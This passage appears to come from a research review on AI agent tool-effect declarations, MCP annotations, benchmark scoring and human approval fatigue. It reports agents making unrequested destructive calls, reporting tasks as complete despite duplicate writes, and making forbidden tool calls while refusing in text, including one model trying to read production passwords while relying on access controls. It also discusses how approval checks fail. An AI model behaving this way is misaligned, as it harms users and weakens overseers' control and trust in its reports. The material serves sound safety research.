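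In these fields, "send email" is destructive and open-world, and neither read-only nor idempotent. These are the defaults, so a client may be unable to tell whether the server's author chose them carefully or never considered the question. "Move file" differs from the defaults in being idempotent and, on a local disk, closed-world. Whether "cancel order" is open-world depends on where the tool runs. The Model Context Protocol project's blog notes that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine.

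Under the schema, hints are not guaranteed to describe a tool's behavior faithfully, and clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The same party supplies both the tool and its annotations, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete files, and a careless author can mislabel one by accident. When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Another reviewer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise made every annotation a hint and left each client to decide how far to trust a server. According to the blog, most clients trust a server because the user installed it.

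Mislabeling a destructive tool as read-only is worse than mislabeling a harmless tool as destructive, because the first error may lead the client to skip a question that mattered, while the second only makes the user answer an unnecessary one. Read strictly, the rule forbids acting on an untrusted label in either direction, but a client would run little risk if it let such labels add checks and never remove them. For guarantees, such as that a tool can't send data out, the blog refers developers to network controls and sandboxing.

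Even accurate annotations would leave out most of what an approver needs. The hints address only two of the six kinds of fact that tend to get lost between a call and its effects, namely whether anyone can undo the action and whether it reaches outsiders. Each is reduced to a single yes or no for the whole tool. The hints don't identify the environment or give the number of items, and they can't describe later consequences or combinations with earlier steps. Trofimov and Novikov made a similar check against eight capabilities that a program needs to recover safely from interrupted or failed work, and found a partial match for only one, the ability to avoid doing the same thing twice. The match is partial because `idempotentHint` indicates that repetition is safe but doesn't supply an idempotency key, an identifier that a service uses to recognise a repeated request.

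Developers can put richer declarations, such as footprints, into a general-purpose metadata field, `_meta`, but only clients written to look for them will use these declarations. By March 2026 the project had five open proposals for new annotations or related features. A working group has since begun considering more broadly whether annotations should be produced at run time. Run-time annotations would matter most for the shell tool, because with a fixed declaration developers have to mark it as destructive regardless of the command it runs.

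### What registered tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov counted the annotations in use. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools, without calling any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four annotation hints and 61.7% had all four. A single publisher raised these figures by supplying 45.0% of the tools, every one with all four hints set. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

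Smaller studies found lower annotation rates. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 servers and found that 58.8% had no annotations. The share was lower, at 41.5%, in an earlier hand-picked sample, because such samples contain many of the well-annotated servers that serve as reference examples. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (about 18%). The three studies sampled different sets of servers, so no single percentage describes MCP tools in general. An auditor should expect roughly half or more of the tools from an unfamiliar publisher to have no annotations.

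In the random draw, every server that offered tools annotated either all of them (72 servers) or none (122), so annotation seems to depend more on the author's habits than on how dangerous a particular tool is. The labels are still more than boilerplate, since 76.7% of the servers in the larger census that had several tools and used the hints gave different combinations to different tools.

The hint about risk, `destructiveHint`, is the least informative. It was present on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but mostly on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. It applied to only 12.9% of all tools, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. (Without the largest publisher, these figures are 11.7% and 3.2%.) The 3.1% figure is not an estimate of how many tools are destructive, because the census recorded what servers declare, not what their code does, and a tool with no annotations counts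 as destructive by default.

Yao and colleagues estimate from their source-code audit that 70% of destructive tools in the registry have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own (95% interval 43% to 88%). Another 20% have the annotation but no confirmation step. The 70% figure is very uncertain, largely because an automated search missed most of the destructive tools, so the researchers had to estimate their share from 40 repositories that they listed in full.

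Of the destructive tools that the search did flag, about 5% had no confirmation step and were labeled read-only or non-destructive. These are dangerous for any client that trusts labels, because the default no longer protects the user. Some of these labels may be accurate under the protocol's narrower definition of destructive, since Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive.

The written descriptions don't make up for the missing annotations either. Of the 1,856 tools, 65% had only a basic description, and 7% had one with any information relevant to security. These descriptions are only slightly better than those of the leaderboard's 128 functions.

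### Learning effects from documents and traces

Running trials for thousands of tools is slow, and many tools change often. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested whether language models can write the declarations from whatever evidence is available. A tool's "contract" lists what the tool requires, what it produces, a risk label such as low, medium or high, and optionally its cost. They gave several models increasing amounts of information about 100 synthetic tools, starting with the name alone and then adding a description, the input and output format, and short documentation. Some models also received *traces*, which are records of the state before and after a call.

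With full documentation instead of the tool's name alone, the average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.77 to 1.00 for the tool's requirements but fell from 0.86 to 0.77 for its products. One cause of the fall was that documentation describes results as a human reader would see them. Several models read that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool in the task needed the identifier of one event, which the traces contained.

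Traces clearly helped in a further test, in which software used the learned contracts to choose which tool to show an agent at each of 283 steps. The software chose the right tool in 84.1% of steps when it used contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, and in every step when it used contracts based on traces. The second score was perfect partly because most traces came from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks and the test also followed correct solutions, so the traces contained the changes the software needed to know about. In practice, logs are full of routine calls and may never include the rare one that overwrites a file.

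"Effects" in these contracts are also narrower than effects in the world. They are mainly information that a later step can use, such as an event identifier, and they help an agent pick the next tool. The risk label comes closer to showing what is destructive, but models did worst on it. Their accuracy was 0.63 from the name alone, 0.67 with a description, and still 0.67 when they also received the input format and documentation. The study never ran the tools for real, so it could not show whether the contracts would miss a side effect that no document mentions.

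The methods work best together. Using a model to draft declarations from documents takes little effort, and if the auditor has the source code, reading it catches behavior that the documents omit. Trials on a copy can then focus on tools that change something, and on tools whose names or labels suggest they are harmless but whose code nobody has seen. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the labels of tools that send, delete or share, because the risk depends on the user's intent and permissions and on the organization's policy, none of which appears in a tool's documentation or traces.

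## Testing whether models act on information about effects

A declaration is useful to a model only if the model behaves differently when it sees one. A tester can check this by running the same task twice, changing only what the interface reveals, and comparing what the model does. The model, the request, the starting data and any faults along the way have to stay the same, because otherwise a difference in behavior could come from an easier task.

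Wang built the AFT-Bench benchmark on this plan. In each matched pair of runs, the same model gets the same task, data and fault through two different interfaces. A log hidden from the model records which changes took effect, and Wang scores each run on that log and the final data instead of the model's closing message. A run in which the model refuses or stops can count as correct if the task's policy called for that.

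Wang's improved interfaces often inform the model and also enforce safe behavior, for instance by discarding a repeated payment, so their gains don't show how much the information alone helped.

### Why end-state checks penalize asking

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose 128 functions Kovalenko and Redchych audited, mainly checks the end state. In its multi-turn tests, a scripted user makes a series of requests, and a reference solution lists the calls that fulfil each one. After each request, the checker compares the state of the simulated services with the state the reference calls would leave. It also checks that the model's results include the information the reference calls returned.

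When the user asks for a file to be deleted, a model that deletes it passes. If the model first asks "Shall I delete it permanently?", the scripted user can't answer and moves on to the next request, so the file is still there and the model fails. Extra calls don't lower the score as long as the final state is correct, so a model could delete the wrong file, recreate it, and still get full marks.

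Kovalenko and Redchych found that 322 of the 734 turns in the test's basic category require a destructive call, and that no reference solution includes a request for confirmation first. In two other categories, a function or a parameter is missing, and models get credit on some turns for asking about it. No turn in any category gives credit for asking permission. When they trained small models to confirm before destructive calls, this lowered the models' scores on the multi-turn tests by about 1.5 points. Those models also made two to four times as many extra write calls as before, which had no effect on the score.

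### Scoring the calls as well

CAREFUL-Bench rescores conversations that a model has already completed. Software replays each call in the simulated services, replays the reference solution alongside it, and compares the two turn by turn using the declared effects. No language model acts as a judge. The software counts:

- unrequested destructive calls, meaning calls to a destructive function that the reference doesn't use in that turn, or more calls to it than the reference makes
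- duplicate writes, where the model successfully makes a non-idempotent write and then repeats it with the same arguments
- redundant reads, where nothing has changed since the model last read the same thing
- failed calls, and extra calls of any kind
- turns in which the model asks a question instead of acting
- destructive calls that no "yes" from the user preceded in the same turn.

A conversation succeeds "under effect safety" if it passes the leaderboard's check and contains no unrequested destructive calls or duplicate writes. A strict version also requires the user to have confirmed every destructive call. The test for unrequested calls compares the number of calls to each function with the number in the reference and ignores their arguments. Deleting the wrong file instead of the right one therefore doesn't count as "unrequested", although the end-state check will normally catch it.

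The researchers scored Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 11 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the 200 conversations in the basic category.

| Model | Official score (%) | Under effect safety (%) | Unrequested destructive calls | Turns with a question instead of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 62.5 | 48 | 0 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 68.5 | 17 | 0 |
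| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 24.5 | 19 | 21 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 24.0 | 23.0 | 77 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 173 | 30 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 9.5 | 9.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Falcon3-7B | 6.5 | 5.5 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 45 | 75 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 117 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 105 |

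The leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, loses 14.5 points for unrequested destructive calls and falls behind Sonnet, which made about a third as many. The order of the open models hardly changes (the rank correlation between scores before and after the deduction is 0.98). Weak models lose few points even when they make many such calls, because most of those conversations failed for other reasons. Phi-4-mini has no recorded destructive calls only because the leaderboard's software couldn't find a valid call in its output. The count of destructive calls and the success rate therefore have to be read together.

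Models make many of the unrequested calls when the function they need is missing. In the category that tests this, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 such calls and lost 22 points, and xLAM-2-3B made 129. The models used a destructive function in place of the missing one. Labelling the destructive function might discourage this, but the model would also need to treat stopping as acceptable.

### Adding effect hints changed nothing measurable

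Kovalenko and Redchych next wrote the declarations into the function descriptions, using the Model Context Protocol's labels for read-only, destructive and idempotent tools. They reran seven of the open models and Haiku on the same 800 conversations without changing anything else or telling the models to use the labels.

Average accuracy changed by less than one point for seven of the eight models and by 1.9 points for Hammer2.1-7B, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls, which the labels should have reduced, fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Haiku's count across the four categories fell from 201 to 193, while Falcon3-7B's rose from 366 to 464.

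A small benefit could still have gone unnoticed. Verdicts from two runs of the same open model under practically equivalent conditions differed on 22 to 147 of the 800 conversations. The significance tests also compared whether conversations passed or failed, not how many destructive calls the models made.

The labels may have added little information, since names such as `rm` and `book_flight` already indicate what the function does. A label also doesn't specify what a model should do about a destructive function. The results therefore don't establish that the models understood the labels and disregarded them. A more informative experiment would give the tools opaque names and independently vary whether the labels appear and whether the system prompt instructs the model to confirm destructive calls. If labels worked only with that instruction, adding one sentence to the prompt would make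 them useful. The researchers note that they have not tested such an instruction.

### Models rarely asked for permission

In a third condition, the scripted user could answer. It approved a proposed destructive action if the reference solution included that action and rejected it otherwise. If the model asked for clarification, the user repeated the request.

Haiku's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, as it gained 84 conversations and lost 49. The other models gained little or nothing. Some never asked, and others asked but did not reliably act on the answer. Qwen3-8B received 38 yes answers and made no tool call after 15 of them.

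Haiku almost never asked for permission, so its gain came from clarifying questions. Of the 800 conversations, 712 require at least one destructive call. Haiku completed 6 of these with every destructive call confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed 1, and the six other models that ran all four categories completed none. Sonnet ran only the basic category under this condition and completed none of its 178 such conversations.

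These figures are less alarming than they sound because the user had asked for the deletion or the booking, usually with every detail, and the researchers had added no instruction to confirm. An agent that asked again each time would add to approval fatigue. Unrequested destructive calls are better evidence of a problem, because the model did something irreversible that the reference solution didn't need.

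The results provide little evidence about the strongest models. The researchers had a budget of $100 for commercial models and estimated that running all three conditions would cost $262 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $580 for Claude Fable 5.1, so they ran neither. Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, never received the hints. The finding that hints change nothing therefore comes only from open models with up to 8 billion parameters and one small commercial model. Sonnet made few unrequested calls, which gives some reason to expect stronger models to be more careful by default but doesn't show whether they use labels.

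### Training small models to confirm

Training might change behavior if labels alone don't. Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld, their simulated office and shop, to train small models on correct solutions to office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. The system prompt included an instruction to confirm before any irreversible action.

Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 53% of 498 office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. After training, it solved 99%, and the first trained version made no destructive calls without confirmation. Training also improved how the model handled cases where the user said there was no need to ask before cancelling an event, from 32% correct to 96%.

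The shop has 17 tools that the model never saw in training. After training, the model's success rate there rose from 74% to between 79% and 83%, depending on the training data. But the number of destructive calls it made without confirmation also rose, from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks. The trained versions paid without asking in roughly half or more of the 28 purchase tasks. If the user then objected to the wording of the answer, the model could pay a second time.

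The likely reason is that the declarations never appeared in the training data, so the model could learn to ask before `delete_event` without learning to ask before irreversible actions in general. To test this, the researchers wrote the declarations into the descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld training conversations. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, not a significant change, and the share of purchase tasks handled properly rose from 32% to 50%. The researchers suspect that a third of the conversations was too few. They suggest renaming every tool in every conversation or adding another domain, but have tried neither.

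Other changes to the training had unexpected drawbacks. Teaching the model to decline when no available tool fitted the request raised its unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop to 64, perhaps because it also learned to use a tool whenever one did fit. Another version, trained on pairs of good and bad actions, made only 5 such calls, but it solved 67% of the shop tasks, compared with 84% for a comparable version trained without the pairs.

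Three other small models showed the same pattern. They made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop before training, and 45, 6 and 39 after it. The comparison is weaker for these models because the untrained versions solved only 8–14% of the shop tasks, so they may seldom have reached the payment step. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers trained most versions only once. A larger model trained on thousands of tools may generalise better, but the researchers didn't test one.

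### Repeated writes when the first outcome is unclear

The evidence on the strongest models is much better for a different problem, the duplicate write, in which the same action is completed twice. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on six simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. The study covers 25,930 runs and uses a record of every completed action to identify duplicates. The instructions normally told the model to do everything exactly once.

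When a service carried out a request but its reply got lost, the six frontier models checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again, and they repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They produced duplicates in 56% of runs when the first request was still on its way and took effect later, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the first of these problems. Suppose a request times out and the service has no way of recognising a repeat. In one possible world the request is lost, and in another it takes effect after a delay δ. A policy that always completes the task in the first world must send the request again within some time *T*. Let λ be the time a completed change takes to become visible. If

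δ > *T* + λ,

then everything the model can look up before it sends the request again is the same in both worlds. It therefore sends the request again in the second world too, and the action happens twice. This is Wang's operational ambiguity with a time limit attached.

Waiting before checking helps when the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule to wait two minutes gave the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the correct result in only 84% of runs.

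Idempotency keys worked much better. Li changed the tools so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key, and four models attached one in 98% of runs that had a fault. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when a model sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when retrying, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness could prevent both errors by assigning one key to each intended action.

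Li also varied only the tool descriptions, in 216 matched runs. Adding a "not idempotent" warning to each write barely changed the duplicate rate, which was 24% with the warning and 22% without it. Removing the statements about how long changes take to become visible raised the rate from 22% to 34%. This makes sense because a model that knows the search index lags by two minutes can wait before trusting an empty result, whereas the warning includes no way to avoid the duplicate.

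Giving models information can also do harm. Frontier models made fewer duplicates with services that offered no way to look up past actions (13%) than with services that did (28–31%). They asked a human operator in 87% of the affected runs when they had no lookup, but usually relied on a lookup when they had one, even if it could not yet show the pending request. In another condition, the harness told the model that the harness would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71% because the harness's check couldn't detect those requests either.

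A person who reads the agent's final report will rarely learn that the agent created a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one.

Wang's matched comparisons support this. Interfaces that made repeated requests safe reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points (95% interval 37.5 to 76.4). Interfaces that rejected changes based on outdated data or withdrawn permission reduced unsafe changes by 50 points. Wang triggered the relevant faults on purpose, so these figures measure the mechanisms' effect when a fault occurs and don't estimate how often faults occur.

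How much a better model helps depends on the fault. Wang tested Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that protection against duplicates made less difference for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two. A tool for checking the final result reduced false reports by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously. In Li's study, GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of runs when a request was delayed, compared with 46–72% for the other frontier models. When the network delivered a request twice, all six models produced duplicates in 74–75% of runs, because no error appeared to indicate a problem.

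### Models that know and act anyway

A less hopeful explanation for the failures above is that models often have the relevant fact and act anyway. Three 2026 studies relevant to this explanation all concern harmful requests, such as attempts to extract patient records, which models have learned to refuse in conversation.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with tools described to them as accessing sensitive data. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorization first, in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs the model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final text. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused.

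The refusal comes from the model's final message, after its tool calls. Some models may have fetched the data, recognised from the result that they shouldn't share it, and only then refused, even though the descriptions had already warned them. Other cases are harder to excuse. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as an attempt at manipulation, and then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read production passwords. The access controls blocked it, but as with the harness that was supposed to check, relying on a safeguard elsewhere made the model less careful.

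Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of order by using separate runs. They gave five open models matched versions of each harmful request, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in plain conversation, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The wording of the requests also changed to suit the tools, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

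The clearest evidence that models still recognize harmful requests when they have tools comes from their internal activity. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, compared this activity in eight open models during harmful and benign requests. A pattern that separated the two in conversation also separated them fairly well when the models had tools (AUROC 0.76 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But at the same strength of this harm signal, the models were less likely to refuse when using tools. Showing the models tools while telling them to answer in prose lowered refusal rates by 6 to 39 percentage points.

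A model may not use a signal that researchers can read inside it. Gupta and colleagues tested a related signal, associated with refusal, by restoring it to its strength in conversation. In four of five models, this prevented only 13–34% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. Both studies of internal activity used open models, and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could.

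These studies show that a model can know an action's effects and fail to act on that knowledge, but they don't show that this explains ordinary accidents. A user who asks for patient records wants the harmful result, unlike a developer who loses a database. The closest evidence for accidents is still Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model did not stop more often when there were clearer signs that the systems were real.

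### What added information can be expected to do

Both explanations probably hold, for different failures. In Li's delayed requests, the model has no way to determine whether the first attempt will still take effect, so an added description could help if it stated how long a request can remain pending. When a model substitutes a destructive function for a missing one, a description of what `rm` does would very likely repeat information the model already has.

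Information seems to help most when the model doesn't already have it and can do something safe with it. Statements about delays meet both conditions because the model can wait, and keys meet them because the model can attach one. A "not idempotent" warning or a destructive label alone does not. Instructions have a larger effect than labels, at least for harmful requests. The safety wording in Cartagena and Teixeira's system prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, but runs with no tool calls also count, so some of the increase may come from the model avoiding tools altogether. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety instructions cut unsafe calls after a refusal in conversation from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

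Where a single mistake would be serious, the harness or the service has to enforce the limit. Enforcement doesn't require the model to behave differently. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but less private data reached their answers. Declarations are still worth writing because a harness can act on a label even when it has no effect on the model's behavior.

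## Measuring how carefully people review approval requests

A harness can respond to a label by sending the call to a person for review. The protection this gives depends on how well that person tells harmful calls from harmless ones, which takes two numbers to measure.

### The two approval rates

The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that approvers allow. The *legitimate approval rate* is the share of harmless, wanted actions that they allow. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, report both because an interface can lower the first by making people refuse everything. An approver who always answers "no" has a perfect unsafe approval rate of 0%, but their legitimate approval rate is also 0%, so the agent never gets anything done. Someone who always answers "yes" scores 100% on both, and someone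 who flips a coin scores about 50% on both. In all three cases the two rates are about equal, which shows that the approver isn't distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones.

In one part of the study, 20 volunteers each answered 12 requests, half of them harmful, on a conventional screen with a short description of the action. They allowed harmful requests less often than harmless ones, but still allowed 66 of 120 (55.0%), compared with 110 of 120 harmless requests (91.7%).

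*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of people who don't work in software. In the condition closest to ordinary practice, 34 participants allowed or refused each of 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day of email and travel. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond what was needed. Participants allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the others.

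Neither unsafe approval rate measures carelessness. The conventional screen in the first study often left out the fact that made a request harmful. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient, and the screen would not show that the agent had built the file from data the user had said must not be sent out. Reading more carefully would not have helped. Yan's screens stated the recipient, the data or the amount of money in plain language, so hidden effects can't explain those approvals, but participants may have had reasons other than carelessness.

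| Action beyond the assigned task | Approvals (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 |

Many people would want the call to the airport, and excluding it lowers the rate from 40% to 32%. Approving the insurance isn't a mistake for someone who wants it, either. Deleting the timesheet is harder to defend, since about a third of participants let the assistant permanently delete a work file that their tasks didn't require it to touch. As with counts of destructive calls, the rate depends on which approvals someone counts as mistakes.

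### What a 97% approval rate can show

In everyday use, nobody marks requests as harmful or harmless, so a company can usually count only how many its users approve. Suppose a share *p* of requests is harmful, and write *U* for the unsafe and *L* for the legitimate approval rate. The overall approval rate is then

*R* = *pU* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

When harmful requests are a tiny share of the total (*p*), the rate at which they are approved (*U*) has almost no influence on the overall approval rate (*R*). Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One approver refuses all 5, along with 25 harmless ones. Another allows all 5 and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, though the first stops every harmful action and the second stops none. To distinguish them using the overall rate, we would need to know whether each approved 97.5% or 97.0% of the harmless requests, and nobody measures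 that so precisely in the field.

A high overall approval rate is informative only if harmful requests are more common than refusals. If 5% of requests were harmful and users approved 97% of all requests, they must have approved at least two in five of the harmful ones, even if every request they refused was harmful.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users click without reviewing, though it grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But if nearly all the commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. The four-point rise could come from growing habit, from models proposing fewer bad commands, or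 from changes in which commands need approval.

A second, more useful comparison is with the plans that Claude Code can present for approval before work begins. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve and are willing to say no. This doesn't mean they should reject commands at a similar rate. Users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as its use of a library they dislike, and doing so is a normal way to steer the work.

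Users' settings show more directly that they find the requests a burden. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The 97% therefore excludes people who have stopped answering requests and many commands that users have already chosen to allow. But these settings don't always indicate trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

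### One dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring the unsafe approval rate requires knowing which requests are harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant one. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a specially prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the request never ran anything harmful.

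Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check that replaces most approval requests in Claude Code's auto mode, and the check blocked 937 (89%). The company reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

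| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' unsafe approval rate was thus 86.4%. For commands like these, adding a tester's review to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands (943 instead of 937).

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed level. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue among people who supervise agents. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue that built up during the session explains only the smaller part of the failures. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving requests after months of similar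 ones at work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who saw it late may have included more people who click quickly, since they get through more requests.

The command in this experiment was visibly dangerous, so any tester who read and understood it had enough information to refuse it. The experiment therefore tested whether people read requests carefully, and it didn't test how they handle requests that hide their effects. If the planted request had been `python3 setup.py`, reading it carefully would have given testers no more reason to refuse it.

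The automated check's 89% is also a score on obvious dangers only. In March, Anthropic reported a harder test with 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know what they agreed to, and some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards.

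The study setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be on their own projects. They had no work of their own to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another study it cites, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own bank passwords did.

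Laboratory studies of Firefox's warning about invalid security certificates found that 55% to 80% of people clicked through, compared with 33% for a similar warning in ordinary browsing. If Anthropic's experiment exaggerated approval rates by the same proportion, people working on their own projects would still approve between a third and a half of clearly dangerous commands. This is a rough guess based on a different kind of warning, but even the low end would make approval a weak safeguard.

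Each tester in the experiment saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether about 14% of people are consistently careful or whether everyone is careful about 14% of the time. In the first case, an organization could choose careful approvers, but in the second it would have to change their working conditions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so their legitimate approval rate is unknown. An earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine tool calls by the company's employees.

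Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they happened to suit the check's rules. In his blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) is convinced that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior. He also points out that the check let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that it has nearly eliminated attacks that use planted instructions.

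### The comparison of production sessions

The same announcement compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

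Unlike the experiment, these sessions had real consequences. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. About 6 manual sessions (6.3% of 100) and 7 automatic ones (2.4% of 300) would then be harmful. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe despite having slightly more harmful sessions. The true numbers may be very different, and if the same share of sessions was flagged in both modes, auto mode's advantage would be real.

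Users also chose their own mode. People who work on sensitive systems may prefer to approve each step, in which case their sessions carried more risk regardless of mode. Or people may use auto mode for their riskiest, longest jobs, in which case the comparison understates its advantage. The model that graded the sessions could also have made mistakes. It had to judge how far a user had "asked for" an action, which is difficult when the user only clicked "yes".

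A fair test would assign the mode at random, count all sessions, and have people who don't know which mode was used grade a sample of the harms. Until someone does that, the 6.3% and 2.4% are weak evidence about which mode is safer, and even weaker evidence about how carefully users read.

### What happened with older warnings

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or when the buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell argue that users had become used to dialogs that demand agreement, probably from software license terms, and most readily accepted dialogs that looked similar. If so, people's response to a dialog depends partly on the others they have seen, including those from other products. That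 would be consistent with many testers approving the dangerous command near the start of a session.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed users before they installed an app. They asked people to install a coupon app, watched whether they looked at the list, and afterwards asked what had been on that page. Of the 24 participants in this part of the study, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 had not looked but knew they existed, and 10 had never noticed them. Three of those who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it. One said, "I used to look...I just stopped doing that." About 90% of apps asked for permissions, so little distinguished the requests that deserved attention.

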